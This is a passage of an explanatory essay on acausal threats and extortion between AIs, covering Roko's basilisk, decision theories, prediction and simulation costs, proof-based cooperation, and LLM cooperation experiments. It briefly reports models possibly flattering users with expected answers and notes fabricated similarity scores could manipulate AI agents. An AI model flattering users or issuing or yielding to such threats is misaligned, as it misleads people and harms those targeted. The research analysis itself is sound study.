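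Stronger models have so far been less sympathetic to causal decision theory (CDT). When asked the same question 100 times, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory every time. One commenter on the experiment suspects that the models are telling users what they expect to hear, because people who bring up such a niche theory usually like it. If so, the models are unlikely to give the independent advice that the commenter on Arnold's post wants.

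Another commenter asked whether companies would fix the problem anyway, since they have strong commercial reasons to make copies of their AIs work well together. The reply was that a company gains when its agents don't sabotage each other, but gains nothing when they reason sensibly about civilisations they will never meet. The commenter who had asked answered that training copies to cooperate would probably push them towards the non-causal theories in general, for the same reason that the experiment pushed Kimi towards CDT. This seems plausible, though nobody in the exchange had tested it.

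CDT protects an agent against threats from other universes if the agent is sure it isn't in a simulation. EDT and the logical decision theories offer no such general protection. Yudkowsky expects agents that follow his theories to refuse blackmail, but if he is wrong, work that moves AIs away from CDT could make them easier to extort.

Thomas Larsen, one of the project's funders, raised a similar doubt on Manifund. He praised the team but called the work "sign uncertain", meaning that even successful research might do more harm than good. He also thought the team was somewhat likely to make no progress.

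### Are early AIs still bad at decision theory?

The proposal's urgency also depends on the order in which AIs gain abilities. The researchers who proposed it wrote in 2025 that AIs were bad at reasoning about decision theory, and they expected this ability to lag behind others, such as persuasion and prediction. If so, important acausal interactions might begin while AIs are powerful but still confused about decision theory.

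Later work by the same researchers has made part of this premise out of date. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 correctly answered 98% of the 407 multiple-choice questions in a test of decision-theoretic ability. The questions are about situations that involve copies of a model or accurate predictions of its behaviour. Knowing what each decision theory recommends in a well-defined puzzle is therefore no longer the bottleneck.

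The broader index, which also covers judging philosophical arguments and holding consistent beliefs, leaves more room for concern. The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, and Cooper and colleagues put the practical ceiling at around 91. An AI facing a possible threat from a civilisation it has never observed would need this kind of judgement, because nobody could tell it the right answer. But scores have risen steadily since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expect models to approach the ceiling on judging arguments in about a year. If that is right, the period when AIs are powerful but philosophically weak could be short, unless they acquire power very quickly.

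The project's plan has moved closer to the commenter's hope that AIs will help with the philosophy. In an update from about December 2025, Nguyen wrote that the team was concentrating on measuring and improving how well language models reason about questions with no available correct answer. The team hopes to use such models as assistants in acausal research. She also announced that the team had drafted 10 to 15 blog posts explaining the field. She posted a final report on the grant around the end of May 2026, after donors had given $80,050.

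The explanatory series had not appeared among the LessWrong posts on Nguyen's page by mid-September 2026. The page lists three explanatory posts from February 2024, but they concern cooperation with distant civilisations. The proposal mentions a longer account of why the work is urgent, available only on request. Outsiders therefore have to judge the urgency largely from a few paragraphs, much as they have to take Yudkowsky's undisclosed obstacles on trust.

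### The Center on Long-Term Risk

Taylor writes in the *Measurement Research Agenda* of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, that the group is primarily concerned with advanced AIs deliberately causing suffering in conflicts with one another. One example would be an AI carrying out a threat after another AI refused its demand, whether or not the two had ever been in contact.

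Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the group, made the case for technical work in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* in August 2023. He expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but he thinks the usual arguments for this are overconfident and lead people to undervalue work on prevention. Conflict leaves both sides worse off than some available deal would, but an agent that doesn't know how the other will respond may still think an aggressive demand is worth the risk, especially if each side gains by committing first.

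He also points out that an AI need not be very good at bargaining to become powerful enough for its bargains to matter. Under pressure from rivals, it might have to establish that its promises are credible before it has worked out a good way to bargain. This problem resembles the worry about weak early AIs in the Manifund proposal, but it requires no acausal influence, since it could also arise between two AIs talking to each other on the same planet.

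The Center on Long-Term Risk now devotes one of its two main research agendas to safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, suppose Bob could make himself mind losing a worthless certificate exactly as much as he minds losing his $10,000, and Alice could destroy the certificate for slightly less than the $500 her button costs. She would then prefer to threaten the certificate. If Bob refused and she followed through, he would still have his money.

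An arrangement of this kind, called a surrogate goal, reduces the damage from failed threats without anyone needing to know how often threats occur, so it appeals to people who disagree about the odds. The group does not assume that AIs would adopt such arrangements on their own. One obstacle is that an agent may demand more once a breakdown in bargaining would do it less harm, and an opponent who foresees this may refuse to take part.

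### Three claims that people often run together

The researchers who rank the subject as important differ over which of three claims they make: that acausal interactions matter, that acausal threats are likely, or that anyone can do something useful about them today. The first claim does not imply the second, and neither implies the third.

Oesterheld, Cooper and Nguyen are the most certain that acausal interactions matter. Critch agrees but expects the results to be benign. Raemon reports knowing roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously and aren't worried about acausal extortion. DiGiovanni is more reserved. He thinks people have overstated how often causal and acausal decision theories lead to different choices in real situations, and he sees no clear pressure that would favour AIs with acausal theories. His support for technical work isn't evidence that acausal influence will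 be important.

None of these researchers claims that acausal threats are likely. The commenter on Arnold's post is worried, but gives no probability. Oesterheld, Cooper and Nguyen warn that AIs could be exploitable, without estimating how many agents would try to exploit them. DiGiovanni expects aggressive demands to be the exception, since fair demands are less risky and more agents will accept them. Even if a sceptic showed that most advanced agents would never make acausal threats, that would not contradict any of these researchers. Their argument for ranking the risk as important depends on how bad the remaining threats would be, and on whether anyone can make them less likely or less harmful.

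Oesterheld, Cooper and Nguyen make the strongest claim about present work, saying it "cannot be deferred to future AI-assisted humans". The Center on Long-Term Risk makes a similar claim about AI conflict in general. The commenter on Arnold's post puts more trust in future competence than in solving the problem now. Another participant in that discussion objected that many questions would matter a lot if people could act on them but are unimportant in practice "because we do not have an attack", meaning a workable way to make progress. The Kimi experiment partly answers this objection by showing that training can change a model's views on decision theory. Nobody has yet shown that such a change would last through later generations of AI or improve how an AI responds to a threat.

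## How accurately each side must predict the other

An acausal threat requires each side to predict what the other will do and what that behaviour depends on. The threatener must predict whether the target will comply, and whether the threat will be the reason. The target must predict whether the threatener will punish refusal, and whether complying would prevent the punishment.

Suppose Roko's AI searches old bank records and finds that, of every 1,000 people who had heard of the scenario, 30 gave away all their spare income. If 29 would have done so anyway out of concern for humanity, the threat of punishment persuaded only one person, who might also have given in to a bluff. The AI would have 970 refusers to punish. With the records, a, the chance that the AI correctly judges whether someone complied, is close to 1. But the AI can't tell from them why anyone gave, so it still has to guess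 p₁ − p₀, the extra compliance that a real policy of punishment produces compared with a bluff. A threatener in another universe has no records, and its a can be as low as 0.5.

The target's reason to obey depends on how much complying lowers the chance of punishment, which is the term (2a − 1)·e in the target's inequality. The target may therefore be quite sure that some future AI will be cruel and still have no reason to obey it.

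The target's insight matters to the threatener too. Let b be the chance that the target correctly tells a real policy from a bluff, and suppose that it complies whenever it thinks the threat is real. Then p₁ is b, p₀ is 1 − b, and execution pays the threatener only if

(2b − 1)G > (1 − b)C.

For Alice, who stands to gain $1,000 and lose $500, b has to exceed 60%. For a threatener that stands to gain 1,000 units and lose one, b has to exceed only about 50.03%. If b is 50%, no gain is large enough to make execution worthwhile, just as no punishment is large enough to make compliance worthwhile if a is 50%.

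AI may soon predict our thoughts and plans better than we can predict it. *Mutual Prediction in Human-AI Coevolution* suggests that it may be the first entity to do so, since people have generally understood the animals and tools around them better than the reverse. This change would raise a but not b, which depends on how well the human predicts the AI.

### Yudkowsky's argument from missing knowledge

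Yudkowsky's 2014 argument starts from cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Under the decision theory he had proposed, an agent should cooperate only if the other's cooperation depends on its own. A good record of past cooperation doesn't show whether the other cooperates conditionally or always, so the agent needs to know how the other reaches its decision.

In that game, both parties want to cooperate, so each has some reason to make itself easy to understand. Yudkowsky thinks they would still need detailed knowledge of each other. In extortion, the target wants the arrangement to fail, and a threatener that would rather bluff has every reason to make its bluff look like a real threat. Yudkowsky concludes that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knows enough to become a target on purpose.

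One LessWrong user who shares Yudkowsky's view said that predicting the AI accurately enough would take mathematics, or reasoning about a specific AI design. A person would have to work out how the AI models her, whether she could tell a real threat from a pretence, and whether the AI could tell that she could.

Yudkowsky hedged the claim with "as I presently understand the situation", and some things have changed since 2014. Researchers can now examine the internal parameters of many AI models and run them as often as they like. But the AI in Roko's scenario still has no code for anyone to read, and observing today's models is a poor substitute for reading it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives theoretical limits on how well an agent's actions can be predicted from its behaviour alone. Those limits also apply to the threatener. An AI with a complete archive of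 someone's messages would still have to infer what she would have done had she believed something else.

A target also has little reason to get better at predicting a threatener. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* argues that in ordinary acausal deals, agents that follow evidential decision theory (EDT) will seek evidence that is easy to get about whether their correlation with a partner is high enough to make the deal worthwhile. They can use this evidence to pick good deals and drop bad ones. The same research could harm a target of extortion, because a threatener has no use for a policy of really carrying out threats until somebody can distinguish it from a bluff.

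### A tiny edge and an enormous punishment

Worried readers usually answer that the knowledge need not be good, because a severe enough punishment makes up for a tiny edge over chance. This is correct on paper, as the target's inequality showed. If a is 0.500000001 and the threatener punishes 1% of those it takes for refusers, complying is still the target's better option once h exceeds 50 billion times k.

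Philosophers call this pattern Pascal's mugging, after a story by Nick Bostrom. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to repay him tomorrow by magic. Pascal doubts him, so the mugger keeps raising the promised sum until it outweighs the doubt. Most people think Pascal should keep his wallet, though they disagree about which step of the calculation is wrong.

The argument may be wrong to assume that the probability stays the same as the stakes grow. If a claim of a hundredfold larger punishment is also a hundred times less likely to be true, enlarging the punishment adds nothing to the argument. The argument may also be wrong to assume that harms can count for more and more without limit. If the worst possible outcome matters a million times as much as a lost evening, (2a − 1)·e must exceed one in a million however large the imagined punishment, and the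 threatener above falls short by a factor of 50,000. The drawback of such a limit is that an agent that accepts it will hardly distinguish between a terrible outcome and one a thousand times larger.

A simpler objection needs neither assumption. Someone who knows only that a is "about 50%" doesn't know whether it is above or below 50%. If a is 0.499999999, complying makes punishment slightly more likely. If she has no evidence either way, her expected benefit from complying is zero, however large h is. She needs a positive reason to think that complying would make punishment less likely. Because Roko's AI has her bank records, she would have reason to think that a is above 50%. The records wouldn't give her a similar reason about e, the chance that the AI punishes at all, because e depends on whether the threat is real.

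*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* asks how a person would feel who had assigned the basilisk a probability of 0.1%, ignored it, and turned out to be wrong. But h is multiplied by how much complying reduces the chance of punishment, not by the chance that such an AI will exist. That reduction could be zero even if the AI were certain to exist. A commenter complained that the post considered "utility" but neglected "expectations".

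Some sceptics put the probability extremely low. In an earlier argument on LessWrong, someone asked whether a superintelligence could drive it below one in 10²⁴, and Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, replied, "Flatly: yes." He reasoned that the AI chooses e, and that a superintelligence would know the person could not tell what it had chosen. He may be right about the AI, but the target can't adopt so low a probability herself unless she is equally certain that he is right. If she thinks there is even a one in a thousand chance that he has overlooked something, her estimate depends almost entirely on what happens in that case. So the sceptic does better to rely on the lack of any evidence that complying helps than on a very small number.

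Acausal influence may also be more reliable than it seems, because a person's decision may correlate with the decisions of a vast number of similar people elsewhere. *ECL potential objections and FAQ* points out that many small chances can add up to a fairly reliable total effect. This is a good answer to someone who dislikes gambling on tiny probabilities, but it doesn't make complying more worthwhile. If a million similar targets all comply, they avert a million times as much expected punishment and incur k a million times, so the inequality is the same as for one target.

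### Does a shared argument amount to a shared policy?

In the main reply to Yudkowsky, *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* suggests that the two sides need to share only a short piece of reasoning. On this view, most of a superintelligent mind has no bearing on whether it punishes people. That depends on a short argument: people who expect punishment for refusing will be more likely to help, so an AI that wants to exist should adopt the policy of punishing. A human can follow this argument, and so can an AI that considers the matter. If the same reasoning runs in both minds, the human and the AI resemble the two prisoners, at least on this question.

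A LessWrong commenter has proposed that, in acausal coordination generally, two agents needn't model each other if both can model and follow something much simpler, such as an idea they have both come across. This is plausible for many conventions. Two drivers who have never met can rely on each other to keep right without knowing anything else about each other.

According to the same commenter, R has only as much influence as P and Q allow it. An AI can work through the argument for punishing, observe that some humans find it compelling, and then decide what to do on other grounds. Yudkowsky and Soares's two calculators agree only because each displays the result of the sum. A more complicated machine could do the sum, store the result and display something else. Someone who knew the result of the sum would then know one of the machine's intermediate steps, but nothing about its output.

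The post's author anticipates the objection that the AI might run the human's reasoning in a sealed-off part of its mind, a "sandbox", and ignore the result. The author concedes that this could work under EDT, but gives two replies. First, under a logical decision theory, the same reasoning determines both what the human should expect and what the AI should do, so the AI can discard the conclusion only if the human was mistaken to think it sound. Second, a human who realised that the AI would discard the conclusion would stop being influenced by it, so the sandbox would not work.

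The reply about soundness relies on something the human can't check. She knows that the argument looks sound to her, but it will determine what the AI does only if it remains sound given everything else the AI knows, including considerations no human has thought of. To rule out considerations that would undermine the argument, she would need the broad understanding of the AI that the reply was meant to make unnecessary.

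The trick does not defeat itself. People who suspect the AI of discarding the conclusion will refuse and the rest will comply, whether or not the AI actually discards it. This leaves b at 50% and gives the AI no reason to keep to the threat.

Another objection is that sceptics who expect advanced agents to follow acausal norms also assume that a simple understanding of other minds can be enough. This is a fair point against anyone who demands a complete model of the other agent in every case. But norms and threats differ in who faces which decision. In a prisoner's dilemma between copies, both face the same decision, including whether to defect at the last moment, and a prisoner who considers defecting knows that her copy is considering it too. In Roko's scenario, only the AI decides whether to spend resources on punishment. The human faces a different decision, whether to donate. She can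 only guess at the AI's reasoning, and the AI can depart from her guess without any matching change on her side.

### AIs that can read or copy each other

Much of this argument weakens between AIs. Game theorists have long studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other's. One program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they cooperate, and neither can do better by switching to a different program, because the other's program would then defect. Neither player can secretly change its mind, provided that the program the other side reads is the one that will run.

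A threatener could submit a program too, one that punishes any program that refuses its demand. A target that could read it would know whether the policy was real, and b would approach 1. The target might not even need to run the program, since proving a fact about a program sometimes takes much less computation than running it. However, today's language models consist of billions of numbers, with no readable passage that states their policy on threats, and having the numbers is not the same as understanding them. AIs that never meet can't exchange code anyway. LessWrong's entry on acausal trade suggests that a superintelligence might infer that others exist, but it could do so without knowing which program any particular one is running.

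Near-copies can predict each other by considering what they would do in the other's position. Suppose one model works for two customers with opposed interests. The instance that receives a threat can consider what it would do with the other customer's instructions, which is good evidence of what the threatener will do because both are the same model. If the model tends to back down after a refusal, both instances can work that out. Exact copies are rare, though. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) notes that to be exact copies, two agents built on language models would need the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. A threatener and its target must differ at least in their instructions, because otherwise they would have no conflict.

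Even exact copies may act differently, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* observes that two instances with the same parameters and the same prompt have the same probability of cooperating, which does not guarantee that they make the same choice. Suppose a threatener forecasts a target's choice by running a copy of it once, and the model complies 90% of the time. The forecast will match the target's choice 82% of the time, but only because both usually comply. The random draws in the two instances are independent, so the copy complies 90% of the time whether the target goes on to comply or refuse. The forecast therefore identifies 90% of compliers and only 10% of refusers. These rates add up to 100%, as they would for any forecast unrelated to the target's choice.

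The copies are linked by the shared reasoning that set the compliance rate at 90%. If different reasoning about threats led the model to comply only 10% of the time, its copies would do the same, and the threatener would see far more refusals. A threat between copies can therefore influence the model's general policy, but not how a single random choice turns out.

A target might try to escape extortion by making itself unpredictable. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested whether language models can do this, using games where a predictable player loses and a task that prescribed how often to make each choice. Without a tool for generating random numbers, no model reliably followed the prescribed probabilities. An AI with such a tool could do better, but a threatener that knew the AI's policy could scale the punishment to its probability of refusing.

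Another weakness of simulation is that a test predicts what an AI will do in a real situation only if the test looks real to the AI. *Evaluation as a cooperation enabling tool* argues that such tests become prohibitively difficult to build as the AI's intelligence increases, and extends its analysis to superintelligences and acausal trade. A target that could recognise a threatener's simulation could comply inside it and refuse outside, so the threatener would mistake a refuser for a complier. If the target couldn't recognise the simulation, it would be in the position described earlier, where even causal decision theory (CDT) allows complying.

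### What experiments with language models have found

The experiments so far mostly concern cooperation, and few involve threats, but they test several abilities that an acausal threat between AIs would require.

Kundu and colleagues tested whether models treat similarity as a reason to cooperate. They gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and a score, from 0% to 100%, for how similar the other player was. Without a score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. With a score, six of the nine always defected at 0%, cooperated steadily more as the score rose, and always cooperated from somewhere between 60% and 80% upward. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, even 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated up to 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then went back to defecting as the score rose further.

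The models' written reasoning suggests that most of them cooperated for selfish reasons. They treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice, and based their calculations on it. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Cuhel, Za and Panos) reports something similar in over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. These models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices correlated with their own as with a correlated copy of themselves. Many current models therefore already act on the kind of dependence that acausal influence requires, even when the other player isn't a copy of them.

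Models are much worse at judging whether the dependence is real. Kundu and colleagues told five models that the similarity score came from comparing sequences of random die rolls or coin tosses, which are unrelated to how anyone plays. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised such scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the random score was 100%. Models also overrated their similarity to one another. When similarity was measured by how often two models gave the same answers to very hard exam questions, the scores were low and the models got about 2% of the possible gain from cooperating. When the models read each other's answers and explanations and judged the similarity themselves, they got about 62%.

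This complicates the sceptical argument. Yudkowsky argues that a threatener has no reason to punish a target that can't tell a real policy from a bluff. But such a target could still lose its resources, because an AI that sees dependence where there is none may give in to a bluff. The researchers warn that people could use fabricated similarity scores to manipulate AI agents.

*Can LLMs Coordinate?* describes a small test of how well five reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could predict one another's answers. Each model answered 75 short prompts and tried to match the others' answers. They did well on prompts such as "A capital in Europe", where Paris is the obvious choice, and worse on open-ended ones. GPT-5 did best, matching an average of 1.84 of the other four models per prompt. A target of acausal extortion has a harder task, because it has to guess an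 unstated demand from a threatener whose existence it has only inferred. The models tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

Prediction is easier with some data about the other side. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Cuhel and colleagues' method needed only five to ten sample scenarios to forecast how a model would behave in others. Its forecasts accounted for 51% of the variation in behaviour on average, and up to 70%. The method is useful for someone who can question the model first, which a threatener in another universe cannot do.

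*Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) examines prediction between agents whose interests partly conflict and who influence each other without communication or other causal contact. In a comment on another group's experiment, Chan distinguished being inclined to cooperate with similar reasoners from being able to do it successfully. The inclination seems to help some recent models avoid defecting against identical copies, but he thinks acausal cooperation between different models also requires "possibly quite advanced" capabilities. A model that simply assumes others reason as it does may cooperate while they defect, and he sees some evidence that GPT-5 is vulnerable to this.

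The benchmark that Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024, now called DTBench, tests a different skill, which is working out what follows from a good prediction. Many of its questions resemble Newcomb's problem, in which an accurate predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects you to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. Claude Fable 5 scored 98% on the ability questions, which is impressive because random guessing would score 40%, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. But the questions stipulate that the prediction is good, so the score doesn't show that the model can make a good prediction or recognise one.

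DTBench also measures which choice a model favours. The original study found that models with more general ability were more likely to take only the closed box, and *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports that every model in a June 2025 check did so. More recently, Oesterheld's team found a correlation of about 0.8 between ability on the benchmark and a preference for EDT's answers over CDT's, and a correlation of 0.97 among Anthropic's models.

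These preferences can still depend on wording. One LessWrong user found that Claude Fable 5 took both boxes by default, but only one when told to ignore what most philosophers think. A threatener would have needed to know the prompt as well as the model to predict its choice.

The attitude questions also reveal little about how a model would respond to extortion. In a discussion of *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a member of the benchmark's team said that the benchmark needed more questions on which EDT and updateless decision theory disagree. Threats are a natural source of such questions. An EDT agent that has already learned of a credible threat may expect the best outcome if it gives in, whereas an updateless agent may refuse because it considers which policy would have been best before it learned of any threat.

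## What simulation and punishment would cost

A threatener that means its threat has to spend resources on finding and modelling its targets, and then on punishing those who refuse. The threatener's inequality has so far counted only the punishment, C. Let M be the cost of finding and modelling one target. A sincere threatener pays M even for targets who comply, because otherwise it can't tell whom to punish. A bluffer can skip this expense, since it will never punish anyone. Execution therefore pays only if

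(p₁ − p₀)G > (1 − p₁)C + M.

Suppose Alice gains $1,000 if Bob gives in and loses $500 if she presses her button, and half of all Bobs would give in to a real threat. For real threats to be worth as much to her as bluffs, they have to raise compliance by 25 percentage points. If she also has to pay a detective $100 to investigate each Bob, they have to raise it by 35 points.

For a threatener in another universe, the search for targets may account for most of M. A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* (2026) argues that agents without any contact know about each other only what they can deduce from a general picture of reality. The possible partners would far outnumber the atoms in the visible universe, too many for even a superintelligence to predict their specific decisions. Roko's AI has a much smaller search because its targets left records on its own planet.

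### Simulating a simulator

A target is harder to model when it is also trying to predict the threatener. Suppose the threatener, A, simulates the target, B, to see whether B will give in. B's decision depends on what A will do, so the simulated B starts a simulation of A, which starts another simulation of B, and so on. Each simulation has to wait for the one inside it, so none of them finishes.

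Programs can escape the regress by stopping at random. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does. When two such programs meet, some layer eventually cooperates without simulating anything, so every layer above it cooperates too. If the probability of stopping is 5%, this takes 19 simulations on average.

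The method fails with three players, because each program must simulate two others. With a 5% chance of stopping, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the tenth generation contains about 600 simulations and the number keeps growing. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same stream of random numbers, which lets each program place its simulations closer to the stopping point. Agents in separate universes have no obvious way to share such a stream.

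A player could save effort by simulating only one of the others, picked at random. But if it sees that player defect, it may not know whether the defector is cheating or punishing a third player for cheating. A threatener who did this would sometimes punish the wrong player.

### Proofs instead of simulations

Critch thinks advanced agents would mostly do without simulations. According to Raemon, he expects most acausal dealings to rely instead on short proofs about what agents would agree to do. A proof can refer to another proof without carrying it out, so two agents can reason about each other without an endless chain.

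One of Critch's tools is Payor's lemma, a result by James Payor. The notation □x means "x is provable". The lemma states that if □(□x → x) → x is provable, then x is provable.

Critch's *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) takes x to be "everyone in the group cooperates". The inner formula, □x → x, then means that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it really will. Critch calls such a group trustworthy. The lemma's condition is that the group will cooperate if it has verified that it is trustworthy. The proof has six lines:

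1. x → (□x → x). If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy, since a group that cooperates anyway also does so when it has verified that it will.
2. □x → □(□x → x). If the group verifiably cooperates, it is therefore verifiably trustworthy.
3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption that if the group is verifiably trustworthy, it cooperates.
4. □x → x. Lines 2 and 3 together show that if the group verifiably cooperates, it cooperates, which is what being trustworthy means.
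5. □(□x → x). Line 4 is a proof that the group is trustworthy, so the group is verifiably trustworthy.
6. x. By line 3, the group cooperates.

The group's members can reach agreement without simulating anyone. They need only a proof that the group follows the rule in line 3, and the agreement then follows by logic. Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) uses the lemma to prove that three agents will cooperate if each checks the group's trustworthiness before joining. An older method, which relies on Löb's theorem, needs about 18 lines of logic.

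*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) finds that two agents using Payor's approach need to reason only two levels deep ("I imagine you imagining me"), whereas the older proof goes four levels deep. By July 2026, however, its author had concluded that the program the post describes was just the original one in another form. Payor's lemma may have made the reasoning easier to follow without giving agents a new ability.

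Real agents would also find such agreements harder to reach than the formal argument suggests. Payor points out in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023) that □ covers proofs of any length, while real agents have limited time. Cooper and colleagues add that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, even though one can simulate the network by running it.

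Uncertainty is also a problem. *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) warns that agreements based on Löb's theorem are fragile, because a small difference in the strength of the agents' proof systems can prevent them from cooperating. Payor's lemma looks more promising for agents that are confident but not certain, and *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* argues for a probabilistic version. Nobody seems to have turned it into a general method for making decisions. Raemon has also heard arguments that superintelligences would rely on simplified models rather than proofs or simulations, much as people predict what a government will do without simulating every citizen.

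### Cheap agreements and cheap threats

If reasoning takes less compute than simulation, it may reduce the compute needed for threats as well as for benign agreements. Payor's proof does not require x to be good for everyone. For example, x could be "the target hands over half its resources and the threatener leaves it alone". A proof could also show the target, without any simulation, that the threat was real.

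A sceptic who argues that simulation takes a lot of computation therefore can't also rely on Critch's acausal norms without further argument. If agents have to simulate one another, both making threats and working out the norms take a lot of computation. If agents can work out the norms by reasoning alone, they may be able to arrive at threats the same way.

Game theory gives a similar reason for caution. By a theorem that Cooper and colleagues build on, programs that can read each other can sustain any achievable outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others did their worst. Alice can reduce Bob to nothing by pressing her button, and Bob can hold her to her original $10,000 by not paying. Some pair of programs therefore sustains the outcome in which Bob pays her $1,000, but another pair sustains the one in which she leaves him alone, and the theorem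 doesn't determine which occurs.

Payor's lemma does give the target some protection, because it applies only if the target has adopted the rule in line 3 for the x in question. One commenter on *Comparing Payor & Löb* regards adopting such a rule as a value judgement. Making a good thing happen because one expects it is reasonable, in the commenter's view, but doing the same with a bad thing is "harmful fatalism". A target has no reason to adopt the rule when x is its own exploitation, unless refusing would be worse. Proofs can make it easy for a threatener to show that it is serious, but the threatener still needs a target that gives in to serious threats.

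### Making simulations cheaper

A threatener can simulate its targets without nesting the simulations. When the simulated target starts to work out what the threatener will do, the threatener can insert a ready-made answer, such as "it will punish refusers", and see whether the target complies. This avoids the regress, but it tests only whether the target would comply if it were convinced. The threatener learns little about p₁ − p₀, because the test does not show whether a real policy would convince the target any better than a bluff.

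A crude simulation may be enough if its purpose is to make the target wonder whether it is being simulated. The threatener then only needs to keep the target from detecting the simulation, so it can leave out whatever the target isn't examining. However, more intelligent targets are harder to fool.

Suppose a threatener runs 99 simulations for every real target, and none of the 100 can tell whether it is simulated. If each counts equally, each has a 99% chance of being simulated. But a threatener that doesn't know which civilisations exist has to invent most of the worlds it simulates. A target may give little weight to being in an invented world if it sees its own as the product of simple physical laws, but it may accept the 99% figure if it can't tell a typical real world from an invented one. The threatener also has to spend computing power on the 99 copies whether they comply or refuse,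 and it gains nothing when they comply because only the real target has anything to give.

Threateners might also share the work. In the discussion of *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, one participant objected that there are so many civilisations that each could study only a sample, and would be tempted to take the benefits of trade without running simulations. The reply was that if every civilisation simulates a million others, each is itself simulated a million times on average. The post also suggests that traders could buy information from neighbours who run simulations for entertainment or research. A threatener could do the same, which might make M very small. But threateners would also be tempted to free-ride, by bluffing while others carried out real punishments.

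Cheaper simulation doesn't necessarily lead to more of it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of a saver deciding whether to let a company's AI manage her $100,000. For $7,000 she can simulate the AI and learn whether it will steal the money. In the outcome where the two do business, she simulates it five times in six, and the company instructs it to steal 7% of the time. If the price fell to $1,000, she would simulate it just as often, but the company would instruct it to steal only 1% of the time. At any price above $20,000, she would never simulate it.

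Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulator always makes the best response to what it learns, which rules out carrying out a threat that no longer benefits it once the target has refused. Under that assumption, free simulation can help the simulated player, who in effect moves first and leaves the simulator to adapt. A target that a threatener models closely could decide to refuse, and a threatener that always makes the best response would then leave it alone.

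### Making punishment cheaper

The usual reply to the objection that punishment takes resources is that a superintelligence would need only a tiny share of what it has. The Sun emits about 4 × 10²⁶ joules per second, while a human brain uses about 20 watts, or about 50 billion joules over eighty years. Even if simulating a person took a million times as much energy as the brain uses, a threatener with the Sun's output could simulate a lifetime with the energy the Sun emits in about a tenth of a nanosecond.

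But having enough resources to simulate and punish someone is not a reason to do it. The inequality compares C with G and does not include the threatener's total resources. If the threatener has so much that a little energy hardly matters to it, the resources it could extort from one person hardly matter either.

Some of the threatener's potential losses also grow with its wealth. If punishing humans added even a one-in-a-million chance that a powerful AI sympathetic to them would later take everything the threatener owned, the expected loss would be a millionth of its wealth. For an owner of many stars, this would be far more than the energy used for the punishment. The probability is invented, and the threatener might know that no such AI was within reach. Still, anyone who calls C negligible has to consider how others would react to the punishment.

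A threatener can cut C further by punishing only some refusers, chosen at random. If it expects copies of itself in many universes to follow the same policy, it can punish only in the universes where some rare random event occurs. If it makes the random choice before it investigates anyone, it also reduces M by the same factor.

Suppose Alice presses the button on only one refusing Bob in a hundred. Her expected cost per refusal drops from $500 to $5. If half of all Bobs still complied, a real policy would need to raise compliance by only 0.25 percentage points over a bluff, down from 25. But Bob's expected loss from refusing also drops, from $10,000 to $100. Since paying costs him $1,000, he now does better to refuse, even if he is certain the threat is real.

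Alice can still reduce her expected cost, because her original threat was about ten times as harsh as it had to be. If she presses the button on 11% of refusers, Bob expects to lose $1,100 by refusing, which is just enough to make him pay. Her expected cost per refusal is then $55, and the required rise in compliance is 2.75 percentage points. If she punished only 1% of refusers, she would need to do $110,000 of harm each time to have the same effect. If the cost of harm rises in proportion, each punishment would cost her $5,500, so her expected cost per refusal would still be $55.

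So a lottery lets a threatener avoid punishing more harshly than the threat requires, but it saves nothing more unless larger harms take fewer resources per unit of harm. That might be true for a threatener that can copy software using almost no resources. But some targets would give only limited weight to even the worst outcome, so the threatener couldn't keep making their punishment less likely and compensate by making it more severe.

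Random punishment is also easy to fake. If a threatener really does punish one refuser in a hundred, there is a 60% chance that the first 50 refusers all escape, just as they would if the threat were a bluff. A target that had to judge from the threatener's record would learn very little.

### When the gain is small too

On their own, the costs of simulation and punishment rule out carrying out threats only when they are large compared with the gain from compliance. A policy of real punishment can raise compliance by at most the share of targets who would give in to it, and by less if some of them would also give in to a bluff. If that share is 1%, carrying out threats isn't worthwhile unless the gain from each target who complies is more than 99 times the cost of punishing one who refuses, even if modelling costs nothing and nobody would fall for a bluff.

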